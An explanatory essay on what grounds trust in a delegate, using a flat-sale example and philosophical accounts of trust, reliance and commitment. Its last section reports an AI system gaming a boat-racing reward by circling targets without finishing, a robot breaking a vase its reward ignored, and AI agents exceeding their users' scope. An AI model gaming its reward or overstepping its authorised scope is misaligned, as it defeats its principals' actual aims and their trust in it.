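# What grounds trust in a delegate: competence, shared goals and shared context

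## What does it mean to trust someone to act for you?

Delegation means letting someone else carry out a task on one's behalf. The principal is the person or organisation that wants the task done, and the delegate is whoever acts for the principal and makes some of the choices along the way. People delegate to lawyers, plumbers, babysitters and colleagues, and now also to AI assistants. Their grounds for trusting a delegate, when they have any, usually concern the delegate's skill, goals, or knowledge of the principal's situation.

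Suppose the owner of a flat has to sell it but works abroad and cannot show buyers round. She would refuse any buyer who meant to evict her tenant, though she has never put this in writing. She could ask the best estate agent in town, who works on commission. She could ask her sister, who wants whatever the owner wants but knows nothing about property. Or she could ask a neighbour who is a competent but not brilliant estate agent, and who knows how she feels about the tenant because they have talked about it.

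The agent offers competence, the ability to do the task well. The sister offers shared goals, since she aims for the outcome the owner wants (writers on AI call this alignment). The neighbour's particular advantage is shared context, meaning knowledge of the facts, history, preferences and unstated limits behind the words "sell my flat".

Competence, shared goals and shared context can each occur without the others. The agent can be superb at selling but care mainly about the commission and never have heard of the tenant's worries. The sister can be devoted to the owner without knowing how to price a flat, or even what the owner wants in this case if they have never discussed the tenant. The neighbour as described also has some competence, so to isolate context, suppose he has never sold anything and wants the tenant evicted for playing late-night music. He couldn't find a buyer and would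 rather the owner sold to the wrong one, but he would still know exactly which buyers she would refuse.

The agent's commission only partly aligns their goals with the owner's. Both earn more from a higher price, but the owner gets far more of the increase. At a commission of 2%, an extra month of viewings that adds £10,000 to the price brings the owner £9,800 and the agent £200, so the agent may reasonably prefer to take the early offer and move on.

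How much this matters in practice is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. Economists have tested whether agents get more for homes they own themselves, and earlier studies reported that they do. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, also used information about each property extracted from written text, and the premium disappeared. They concluded that the earlier studies had left out relevant features of the homes and wrongly attributed the premium to the agents' informational advantage. Lopez (2021), in *Asymmetric information and personal affiliations in brokered housing transactions*, did find a premium. Sellers with a real estate licence got about 1.6% more, or $3,200, and sellers with a licensed relative, such as a spouse or sibling, got a similar premium. This is roughly what one would expect if relatives combine skill with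 loyalty, but it could also come from free advice. The flat example depends only on the possibility that agent and owner want different things, whatever the average size of the gap.

### Discretion

The owner can't write down every step of the sale in advance, so she needs more from a delegate than the ability to follow instructions. "Sell the flat" leaves open the asking price, when to lower it, which repairs to make, how to answer a buyer who asks about the damp, and whose offer to accept. The choices a task leaves to the delegate are called the delegate's discretion.

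In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier analyses trust as letting others take care of something one cares about, where taking care of it involves some discretionary power. A reader of the paper objected that some errands leave no room for choice. A parent who sends a child to the corner mailbox with an important letter, for example, seems to grant no discretion. Baier replied that life is full of surprises. In Washington, on Inauguration Day, the authorities sealed the mailboxes as a security precaution. If that happens, the parent trusts the child to have the sense to bring the letter home, rather than leave it on the ledge or wander off in search of another box. So a principal can grant discretion without meaning to, because no instruction covers everything that might happen. Selling a flat involves months of negotiation, in which an agent will meet many situations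 that the seller's instructions don't cover.

Discretion is also what makes delegating worthwhile. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, calls trust an "agency multiplier", comparing it to the artillery and engineers that multiply the fighting power of infantry. People get more done, faster and over a wider range, by trusting others than by doing everything alone. An owner who had to approve every sentence the agent spoke to a buyer would lose most of that gain.

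But the freedom that lets a delegate do well also lets them do badly without anyone noticing. Baier gives the examples of surgeons and plumbers, whose customers have to let them decide what will put things right. If they act incompetently, negligently or with ill intent, they can present the result as an honest exercise of judgement. Suppose the flat sells for 5% less than the owner hoped. The market may have dipped, the agent may have been lazy, or the agent may have favoured a cousin who wanted to buy it. An owner who is abroad can't tell which from the price alone. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) added the element of time, writing that to trust is to let the other person decide how to advance one's welfare and "to delay the accounting for a while", a delay during which the principal is exposed.

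Discretion makes trust necessary because the owner has to act before she can check, and some things she will never be able to check. In a lecture on the University of Cambridge's website, the philosopher Onora O'Neill likewise argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that they don't need it where they have guarantees or proofs.

Discretion has limits as well. The delegate's scope is the set of actions that the principal has authorised, expressly or by implication. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because nobody entrusted the decor to him. The owner's sister would make the same mistake if, out of affection, she spent the owner's savings on a new kitchen before the first viewing. Baier thinks that normal people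 pick up the cues that mark these limits. They often do, but this takes knowledge of the principal's circumstances, and philosophical accounts tend to treat that knowledge as part of competence. This report treats it separately, because a highly skilled agent may know little about a particular owner.

That knowledge also carries a risk, as another of Baier's examples shows. In Greek villages and small Austrian towns, postmen told her the contents of her mail as they handed it over. Their interest in her affairs went beyond the usual idea of the job and could have let them blackmail her. But it also meant that they knew when and where she had moved, so they delivered her letters to the new address without instructions. The neighbour who knows all about the tenant can protect him better than the agent can, but the neighbour also knows how badly the owner needs the money, which a buyer would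 like to know.

The owner can avoid the problem to some extent by setting a minimum price and asking the agent to call her before accepting any offer. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, there may be a threshold beyond which the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the case of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work and then secretly follows the car. Following the car seems to end the trust, while buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car doesn't, even though it also reduces the risk. Nobody has drawn the line exactly, but a minimum price for the flat looks more like buying insurance, and a demand to listen in on every phone call looks more like following the car.

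### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C, so the third place holds the flat rather than its sale. The owner may trust her sister to look after the keys and be kind to the tenant, but not to choose an asking price. The question of whether she trusts her sister therefore has no useful answer until someone names the task.

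People also say that A trusts B without naming a task, and philosophers dispute which form is basic. Most hold that general trust in a person derives from trust in particular matters. Paul Faulkner argues the reverse, pointing out that infants trust their mothers without any task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, and note that hardly anyone thinks Antony's love for Cleopatra derives from love of something in particular about her. The dispute matters little for delegation, which always involves a task. But people can easily slip from one form of trust to the other. The owner trusts her sister in general, and may hand over the sale because of that.

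Trust is also narrower than reliance. Relying on someone or something means acting on the expectation that it will perform, for whatever reason. On Richard Holton's account, which many philosophers share, this does not require certainty, only planning on the supposition that it will. The owner relies on the boiler to last until completion, even though she may doubt that it will. Reliance on people can be just as impersonal. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but not let down. She also describes shoppers who no longer trust the people around them but may still rely on security guards to frighten off anyone who would poison the food.

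Trust is reliance that leaves the principal open to being let down by the delegate or, in Baier's stronger word, betrayed. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. If the owner counts only on the agent's desire for a commission, many would say that she relies on the agent but does not trust them. The same distinction underlies the debate over whether people can trust an AI assistant or only rely on it.

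Trust is the principal's attitude, while trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a delegate that make that trust well placed. A principal can trust an untrustworthy delegate or distrust a trustworthy one. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings, with disastrous results. She therefore rejects the common aim of increasing trust in general, and wants "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". In her view, placing trust well means judging a person's competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters", in the words of the summary of her work in *O'Neill 1*, part of the REF, the British government's assessment of university research.

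Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how trustworthy the delegate is for the task at hand. A well-calibrated owner would trust the agent a good deal on price and very little on the tenant, and might do the reverse with the neighbour. Trusting too little is also a failure of calibration, and it can insult an honest person and deprive the principal of good help. But a person can decline to rely on someone without distrusting them. In Katherine Hawley's example, a person may choose not to ask a colleague for help because the colleague is terribly busy. The owner can likewise pass over her sister without distrusting her, and should probably tell her so.

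### Three questions that people run together

Much confusion about trust comes from mixing up the questions of what trust is, what causes people to trust, and what justifies them in trusting.

Philosophers have not settled on an analysis of the concept of trust. Simpson sorts their accounts by how one should assess the attitude. Cognitive accounts treat trust as something to assess mainly for truth, like a belief, while non-cognitive accounts treat it as something to assess practically, for instance by whether it helps a relationship flourish. Most philosophers are still looking for a single attitude that counts as trust, but Simpson thinks this search is misguided because people apply the word inventively to different things.

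The causes of trust are a matter for psychology and social science. Baier points out that infants trust before they could have any reasons, and that some innate trust seems necessary for a creature to accept its first food from another. Among adults, social stereotypes influence who gets trusted. The owner may trust the agent because of an accent or a good suit, which would explain her trust without justifying it.

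An owner choosing between three candidates has to decide whether trusting one of them is justified, and that question has two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the person trusted really is trustworthy. If an owner checks an agent's record, rings former clients and still falls victim to a fraud that nobody could have foreseen, the trust was justified but not well-grounded. An owner who picks an honest agent by tossing a coin has well-grounded trust without any justification for it.

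Simpson argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. What philosophers call therapeutic trust seems to be an exception. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while believing that he may well abuse their trust, because they hope that being treated as responsible will eventually make him so. This can be sensible because of the good it may do the teenager. But if the owner gave the sale to an irresponsible nephew in the same hope, she would still have no reason to expect a good price.

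It would be a similar mistake for the owner to judge this agent by survey research on trust. For decades, researchers in many countries have asked people whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful with them. In the studies that Simpson collects, more trusting respondents report better health, live longer, are happier and are better at detecting lies, although one study finds that too much trust lowers income. These are correlations between a person's general outlook and how their life goes, so they give the owner no evidence about this agent.

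Still, Simpson allows that the reasons that explain a person's trust may sometimes also justify it. The owner trusts her sister because of thirty years of loyalty, which are also good evidence of what her sister wants. But they are no evidence that her sister can price a flat. For that the owner would need a record of sales, which the agent has and her sister lacks. Neither the loyalty nor the sales record would show whether the delegate knows about the tenant. The simplest way to find out is to ask, but an owner who has never thought of her feelings about the tenant as an instruction may not think to ask.

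## Must a trusted delegate share your goals, or only keep its commitments?

An owner can learn from an agent's good sales record that the agent is able to sell her flat, but not whether the agent will use that skill for her benefit. Philosophers agree that trusting a delegate involves relying on some competence, but disagree about what else it involves. Shared goals are one candidate, since a delegate who wants what the principal wants has no reason to cheat her. Some philosophers think the delegate only has to keep a commitment, and people do trust solicitors who take no interest in their lives.

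Philosophers of trust often test their proposals by asking when a person could feel betrayed rather than merely disappointed. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen updates the example of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, and adds a promise. A teacher who leaves for class each day when a colleague walks past the door can't reasonably complain if the colleague doesn't pass one day. If the colleague had promised to knock and then forgot, the teacher could complain, and would feel betrayed. The colleague is equally able to walk down the corridor in both cases and need not like the teacher any better in the second, so here, at least, the commitment makes the difference.

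### Predicting what the delegate will do

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as one person's subjective probability that another will do something that affects her plans, judged before she can check whether they have done it. His definition does not mention betrayal. Economists often use the word in a similar way. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes a purely calculative theory in which people form probabilities about what others will do and want to save the cost of gathering information.

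The owner could use such a probability to decide whether to delegate the sale. Suppose she gains £10,000 if the agent handles it well and loses £30,000 if the agent handles it badly. If p is the probability that the agent does well, she comes out ahead on average when 10,000p is greater than 30,000(1 − p), or when p is above 0.75. The calculation is the same whether the agent is motivated by devotion to her, fear of a lawsuit or habit.

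The philosopher Karen Jones calls theories of this kind "risk-assessment views" and objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance. On Gambetta's definition, Kant's neighbours trusted Kant, and a man in an example of Katherine Hawley's trusts his colleague. The colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is a bad judge of quantities, and he eats what she leaves. If she brings the right amount one day, he will go hungry, but she won't have let him down.

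Gambetta's defenders can reply that the owner wants a sale and does not particularly need the right to feel betrayed. Paul Faulkner accepts part of this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He distinguishes two kinds of trust, so the dispute is partly about what the word "trust" means. "Predictive trust" is relying on someone and believing they will come through, and it cannot be betrayed. "Affective trust" adds the thought that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason.

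Someone choosing a delegate needs to know why the delegate might fail, as well as how often. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and that the person who trusts needs a theory of the other's mind. A seller might give two agents the same 80% chance of doing well, one because they sometimes forget to return calls and the other because they might take a payment from a buyer. A weekly reminder would help only with the forgetful agent, while a very rich buyer would increase the risk only with the corrupt one.

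The political scientist Russell Hardin used the term "encapsulated interest" for one reason a delegate might do what it is trusted to do. On his account, a trustworthy delegate wants its relationship with the principal to continue, so it treats the principal's interests as part of its own. If a landlord cares about the tenants, an agent who hopes to manage twenty flats for that landlord has a reason to look after them, even if the agent doesn't care about them. Encapsulated interest resembles shared goals much more closely than a commission does, because it gives the agent a stake in whatever the principal cares about, not only in the price. It also lets Hardin separate trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walks, relied on him without trusting him in this sense, because they had no reason to think he took their clocks into account.

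The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Hardin's view. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so he can daydream about having sex with them. He serves enough of their interests to keep the relationship going, yet they wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Hardin can reply that trust concerns a particular matter. In Banu's summary of his view, the delegate has to take on the other person's interests "in the relevant matter", so the women might trust the employer to pay them on time but not in other respects.

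That reply is incomplete, because the employer keeps the relationship by hiding the interest he neglects. A wish to keep a client protects only interests whose neglect the client would notice. If the owner is unlikely ever to hear about the tenant's eviction, the agent who wants her future business will protect her price, which she can see, more carefully than the tenant's home.

### Wishing the principal well

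Baier thinks trusting people means relying on their goodwill rather than on their habits, fears or greed. The two kinds of reliance often mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

Goodwill matters to Baier because people can't look after everything they value alone, and anyone close enough to look after a thing is also close enough to damage it. An owner who hands over the keys gives the agent the power to do either. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

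In her view, the best ground for such confidence is that the thing entrusted is a common good, so the delegate would also lose by harming it. A child can trust her parents with her health because they care about it too, even if partly from pride or a wish to carry on the family name. This is something like shared goals, but only for the thing entrusted, and it leaves room for disagreement about means. An old-fashioned father who leaves the children's care to their mother is sensible to trust her if he thinks she knows better than he does what they need. He would be foolish to trust her if her idea of what it meant for them to grow up well were radically different from his.

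Goodwill towards a person doesn't guarantee even this much agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* describes an employer who cares about the women who work for him but believes stereotypes about their intelligence, and so spares them difficult tasks they would welcome. They may see that he means well and still not trust him. Similarly, the owner's sister might decide out of love that the owner should stop worrying about the tenant and take the highest offer. Some philosophers, including Bernd Lahno and Carolyn McLeod, respond that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests. Theirs is the proposal closest to requiring shared goals.

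Other critics think that trust does not require goodwill. As Nguyen reports, O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any goodwill. An estate agent can find the owner rude and still get her an excellent price.

Baier has a possible reply. In places she requires only minimal goodwill, and she says she takes for granted the expertise and lack of ill will of the plumber who comes to clear her drains. Jones went further in a 1996 paper, where she suggested that goodwill could include conscientiousness. That would cover the agent who dislikes the owner, but Jones later gave up the idea. She worried that such a broad sense of goodwill was a catch-all, meaning only that the delegate had some positive motive, perhaps not even one directed at the person who trusted them.

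In Jones's 1996 account, a person who trusts is optimistic about the other's goodwill and competence, and also expects the other to be moved in her favour by the thought that she is counting on them. This second part helps explain why trust can be unwelcome. A neighbour who learns that a woman expects him to sell her flat as a favour won't mind that she thinks he is kind, but he may well mind that she is counting on his kindness.

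The optimism in this account is a feeling, which Jones doesn't explain in terms of belief. Cogley objects that she makes trust into a kind of hope, and so has to count people as trusting when they clearly aren't. He thinks trust is better understood as a type of belief. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this objection. A person lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts, and remains hopeful despite having lost trust years ago. An owner may feel just as hopeful about an agent, but that hope would be a poor reason to hand over the flat.

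In her later work, Jones keeps the competence requirement but drops goodwill. She holds that a trustworthy person treats being counted on to do something as a reason to do it. The agent who dislikes the owner can easily pass this test. Kant fails it because his neighbours' dependence on his walk gave him no reason to take it. The colleague who doesn't know that anyone depends on her leftovers fails it too. The delegate also doesn't need to share the principal's goal beforehand. An agent who doesn't care whether the flat sells may still try hard to sell it because the owner is depending on them.

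Philip Pettit suggests that people want others to think well of them, and so tend to respond well when someone trusts them. Victoria McGeer doubts that this is dependable. She argues that once delegates see the trust as a cunning way to make them behave, they will refuse to live up to it. Baier proposes a related moral test, on which a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either party relies on a quality in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. Love, concern for a common good and professional pride usually survive such knowledge, whereas fear and ignorance usually don't. The owner loses nothing by telling the agent that she is counting on their professional pride, but she would lose a good deal by telling them that she is counting on their not knowing what other sellers pay.

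### Having a claim on the delegate

A confidence trickster also relies on goodwill. He might pretend to be stranded at a station and ask a stranger for the fare, counting on her kindness and expecting her to be moved by the thought that he depends on her. He seems to meet both Baier's and the early Jones's conditions for trust, yet hardly anyone would say that he trusts her.

Richard Holton used the trickster as an objection to Baier, and proposed that trust is reliance from the participant stance. To take this stance towards people is to treat them as answerable for what they do, and to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they come through. The owner takes it towards her agent but not towards her boiler, and Holton thinks the trickster treats his victim more like the boiler. On Holton's view, the principal's attitude turns reliance into trust, so the delegate doesn't need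 any special motive.

Using Bernard Madoff as his trickster, Cogley argues that this doesn't solve the problem, given plausible assumptions about what the stance involves. It might fail because a fraudster can resent a victim who backs out at the last minute as sincerely as an honest man resents a broken promise. Cogley's own solution is that a person who trusts someone believes that the other owes her goodwill, which Madoff could hardly have believed about his victims.

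*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* starts from a puzzle about how reliance can become trust. People rely on things for practical reasons, but practical reasons don't seem to produce trust. The owner may rely on the only agent in town because she has no choice, but that won't make her trust them. For the same reason, Baier says, adults can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. They either trust the speaker already or want to know why they should. She regards promises as an exception, and a remarkable social invention. Once a society has the custom of promising, a person can accept a stranger's promise and count on his help "although he bears me no real kindness", a phrase she adapts from Hume.

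Hawley extends this idea from promises to all commitments. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motives. The man who lives on leftovers merely relies on his colleague. But suppose they regularly enjoy eating together, she describes what she plans to bring tomorrow, and he says how much he is looking forward to it. She may then have taken on a commitment without saying "I promise". If so, he can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if she forgets.

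Hawley and Baier would disagree about a slightly different version of the case. If the colleague packs extra food because she is fond of the man, and he knows it, he is relying on her goodwill. Baier would call that trust, but Hawley wouldn't without a commitment from her. Hawley seems right that the man couldn't demand an apology when the extra food stopped. But he might well feel hurt, which he wouldn't if she had simply learned to judge quantities, and Baier can explain that hurt better.

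Hawley can account for the agent who dislikes the owner, because the agent made a commitment by agreeing to act for her. The trickster needn't be a problem either, since a promise obtained by fraud doesn't bind and he knows that his victim owes him nothing. Hawley can also explain why the owner may pass over her sister without distrusting her. On this account, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and not rely on them to meet it, and the sister hasn't made one.

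Lewendon-Evans, in a review of Hawley's 2019 book *How To Be Trustworthy*, writes that Hawley bases both trust and trustworthiness on commitment. Hawley thinks trustworthy people avoid commitments they will not fulfil, so they should agree only to what they are competent to do. On this view, a kind brother-in-law who offers to sell your flat without knowing how has already been untrustworthy, however hard he tries afterwards.

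Some of Hawley's critics object to the reliance in her definition. Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, argues that distrust is wariness, and that people can be wary of someone while relying on them. An owner who has to use the only agent in town may hand over the sale and distrust the agent throughout. Hawley could answer that the owner relies on the agent to find buyers but not to report every offer honestly, which is why she rings the buyers herself. This answer works as long as she can check. If she has to depend on the agent's honesty too, Kirton's distinction between relying on someone and feeling assured about them describes her position better. Kelsall keeps commitment in his account but drops reliance, partly because he thinks that accounts based on reliance can't explain how people come to trust each other again after a betrayal.

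Many owners sign with a firm, so it matters whether a firm can also be a trusted delegate. Hawley was sceptical because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to groups. Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023) defends a commitment account against her doubts.

### No longer checking

Nguyen describes a form of trust that consists of relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind, and that involves neither motives nor commitments. A walker in a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but examines it before each step, and so doesn't trust it in this sense. On firm ground, the same walker trusts it and thinks about something else. An occasional doubt doesn't end this kind of trust, because it is a general disposition not to question whether the thing is reliable.

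If trusting something means no longer questioning it, as Nguyen argues, then people can trust a climbing rope or their own legs. Most philosophers would object that such things can't betray anyone. Nguyen points out that people talk as though they could, for instance when they say after an earthquake that the ground betrayed them. He compares the feeling to being let down by one's own shaky hands or failing memory. When people stop questioning a thing, they make it part of their own thinking and acting, so when it fails they feel that part of themselves has failed.

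Sanford Goldberg suggests instead that people who feel betrayed by a product really blame its makers. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended. Nguyen doesn't think that ropes deserve moral criticism, or that his account should replace the others. If Kant's neighbours had stopped wondering whether he would appear, they could have trusted him in Nguyen's sense while merely relying on him in Baier's.

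Nguyen's account, unlike the others, captures the fact that delegation saves the owner time only if she eventually stops calling the agent for news. But she might stop because the agent is honest or because the agent is charming, so her willingness to stop asking doesn't help her decide who deserves her trust. It also makes her slower to notice when something has gone wrong.

The table shows what each account asks of a delegate or, for Holton and Nguyen, of the principal's attitude.

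| Account | Competence | Motive | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetta: prediction | Counts only towards the probability | Any | Not required |
| Hardin: encapsulated interest | Required | A wish to keep the relationship, which makes the principal's interests matter | Not required |
| Baier: goodwill | Required | Goodwill, or at least no ill will | Not required |
| Jones, 1996: optimism | Required | Goodwill, and being open to the thought that someone is counting on them | Not required |
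| Jones, later: responsiveness | Required | Treats the principal's dependence as a reason to act | Not required |
| Holton: participant stance | Enough to rely on | Any, but the principal is ready to feel betrayed | Not required |
| Hawley: commitment | Enough to do what they agreed to | Any | Required, whether stated or implied |
| Nguyen: unquestioning attitude | The principal no longer questions it | Any, or none | Not required |

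### When the instructions run out

When instructions are clear, a delegate's motives often make no practical difference. The owner might tell the agent to accept nothing below £300,000, and to sell only to a buyer who agrees in writing to let the tenant stay for two years. An agent who is fond of the tenant will turn away the same buyers as one who has never thought about him. The agent doesn't need to share the owner's goals, because her instructions already cover them.

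She does need the agent to follow the instructions, and a commitment gives an honest agent a reason to. An incentive can do the same for a less honest one, if she can detect a breach and penalize it. Baier argues that contracts let mutually suspicious strangers deal with each other at little risk, because each side knows exactly what it may expect and a court can establish a breach and set the damages. But people can write terms only for the events they imagine. It would never occur to Baier to make her plumber promise not to blow her up, and she couldn't list the permitted ways of clearing a drain unless she were a plumber herself.

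The owner's instructions have gaps too. A buyer offers £320,000 and agrees in writing to let the tenant stay, but mentions that builders will be in the flat for most of the two years and that he expects the tenant to leave of his own accord. The offer meets both instructions. An agent who thinks only of the commission will accept it, and one who only follows the instructions has no reason to refuse. An agent who wants what the owner wants, and knows how she feels about the tenant, will ring her before accepting.

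A defender of Hawley can say that the agent agreed to more than the stated terms. The colleague who described tomorrow's lunch took on a commitment that nobody spelled out, and an agent who acts for the owner may likewise have committed to serving her interests in general. This is a good reply, but such an open commitment is much harder to keep without caring about the owner's goals. The agent has to work out what she would want and put it ahead of the commission, which is most of what sharing her goals would involve. The commitment is also harder to enforce, because if she complains, the agent can say that £20,000 above the minimum looked like a good way to serve her interests.

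Keeping a promise can even be a reason to trust someone less. Baier imagines someone who promised to help her move house and arrives saying that he has left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he couldn't break his promise. She would accept no more promises from him. Even if he had a weightier commitment to his mother, as Hawley might say, he would still need judgement to see that it mattered more. Baier finds the same fault in Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, who insists on the exact terms of his bond and ignores the unwritten exceptions that people generally understand.

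Incentives alone work less well than commitments where there are gaps. In Baier's discussion of the old-fashioned marriage, the husband can keep trusting his wife with the children as long as he believes she has some sympathy with his aims, even if fear of losing his support also keeps her in line. If he concludes that only the fear is left, he no longer trusts her. If he is sensible, he will then cut her discretion "to virtually zero", because she could use it to thwart him and escape his power. Baier does not recommend such marriages, and thinks something is rotten in any trust that depends on threats. But her reasoning also applies to an agent who cares only about the commission. The owner should approve every buyer herself, even though she will lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

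The prospect of a long relationship can fill more of the gaps. Baier mentions an unpublished paper by the economist Peter Murrell on franchise contracts, which typically leave the franchisee's duties vague. Yet the company that owns the trademark seldom ends a contract. Murrell connects this with how long the contracts last, and with the company's interest in keeping its franchisees' trust and maintaining quality by gentler means. This fits Hardin's account well, since two parties who expect to deal with each other for years both have a reason to settle an unforeseen question in a way the other can accept.

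A person selling a single flat from abroad can't offer her agent years of further business, so a commission and a contract will protect her only in situations her instructions cover. In other situations, she needs a delegate who gives her aims some weight, whether out of affection, professional pride or a sense that she is depending on them. Her sister would do that without a contract, but would call about the builders only if she knew that the owner cared about the tenant.

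## Why can an able and loyal delegate still get it wrong?

Suppose the owner's sister is a skilled estate agent with twenty years' experience and has only the owner's interests in mind. She sells the flat for £330,000, more than anyone expected, to a buyer who gives the tenant notice a week after completion. The owner would have refused this buyer, but nobody told the sister how the owner felt about the tenant.

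The sister lacked shared context. She didn't know what the seller thought about the tenant, and she couldn't have learned it from twenty years of selling flats or from her affection for the seller. Her affection might have prompted her to ask, though.

### Common ground

People need common ground to act together, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Two pianists can't begin a duet unless each believes they are about to play the same piece. As they play, they must keep updating their common ground to adjust to each other's tempo and loudness.

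Mutual knowledge requires both people to know a fact and to know that the other knows it. Suppose the owner writes to her sister, "Take the best offer." If it is mutual knowledge that the owner wants the tenant to stay, her sister will understand this as the best offer from a buyer who will keep him. But suppose the sister has only heard about the owner's wish from a cousin, and the owner doesn't know that. Although the sister knows the relevant fact, she can't tell how to read the instruction, because the owner may have changed her mind or may never have meant her feelings to affect the sale.

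A false belief in common ground is more dangerous. If the owner wrongly thinks she told her sister about the tenant last Christmas, she will see no need to mention him in her instructions.

Clark and Brennan call the process of adding to common ground "grounding". A speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She checks that she heard the end of the question, he confirms it, and she answers no. On this account, he hadn't managed to ask her the question until she showed that she understood it.

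A reply that shows how someone interpreted a request is much better evidence of understanding than simple agreement. In a Marx Brothers joke that Clark and Brennan quote, Groucho tells Chico he wants him to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where. If Chico had just nodded, Groucho wouldn't have discovered the mistake. Similarly, an owner who says "sell my flat" learns very little if her sister replies "of course", but if her sister replies "I'll look for someone who wants to move in by June", the owner will realise at once that her instruction left something out.

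People seek only enough understanding "for current purposes", so they ask for more evidence when a mistake would matter more. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes a man who is arranging to meet someone at a restaurant and needs less confirmation if he will be at the bar anyway. The two parties may also disagree about how much understanding is enough. A five-year-old may think he has understood the rules of a game long before his father thinks so. An agent who has sold hundreds of flats may likewise feel ready to start before the owner has said everything that matters.

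Distance makes this harder. Face to face, the owner would notice a puzzled look, and her sister could interrupt. By email they can reread and revise what they write, but each exchange takes more effort, so people put more into each message. An owner abroad might send two pages of instructions and get back only "fine", which doesn't show whether her sister understood them.

### What the instructions leave out

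Even a careful exchange can't establish common ground about events that neither side has imagined. Economists and legal scholars face the same problem with contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify what a delegate receives for every possible action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why people rarely manage to write one. Even when people can foresee an event, drafting terms for it takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of what matters, such as how hard the delegate tried.

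People also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then, or worry that raising a subject would reveal too much. An owner who needs the money from a sale by June might leave the deadline out of her instructions in case a buyer hears of it.

A contract can look complete and still depend on terms it doesn't state. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Human contracts work despite such gaps because law and custom supply implied terms.

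Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, think designers of AI systems face a similar problem. In one common training method, designers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

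"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a human worker, using an example from earlier research. Both get a reward for every box they carry across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks round it because she knows that breaking it could cost her money or her job, and that she would feel ashamed.

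On this view, reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't think of everything, engineering is expensive, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see one important difference. A human delegate arrives with interests of their own, while an AI system's goal comes from its designers. But if the reward function leaves out something the designers care about, the missing context may become a difference between the trained system's goal and theirs. A human delegate who doesn't know about the vase, by contrast, still wants to please the principal once someone points it out.

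They consider writing all human norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they conjecture that AI systems will instead need some way to consult the norms of the people around them, as the worker does. Nobody will care about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but breaking it may be unforgivable if the same people hold it sacred. Since 2018, AI assistants trained on large amounts of human writing have absorbed many of these norms, although AI agents still sometimes exceed the scope their users gave them.

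Almost everyone knows that a worker shouldn't break a client's vase, but no such norm requires a seller to protect a tenant, and many sellers would gladly take a higher price from a buyer who wanted the flat empty. The sister's instructions didn't cover the tenant, so she assumed the owner wanted what sellers usually want, and she was wrong. To get it right, she needed to know something about this particular owner, and her long experience may even have made her less likely to wonder whether this owner was different.

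Stronger incentives wouldn't have helped. In economics, one way to align an agent with a principal is to sell the agent the whole project, provided the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money. The agent pays the owner a lump sum for the flat, resells it and keeps the proceeds, so the agent has every reason to get the best price. This works if the owner cares only about money. If the owner also cares what happens to the tenant, it makes matters worse, because the price doesn't account for that.

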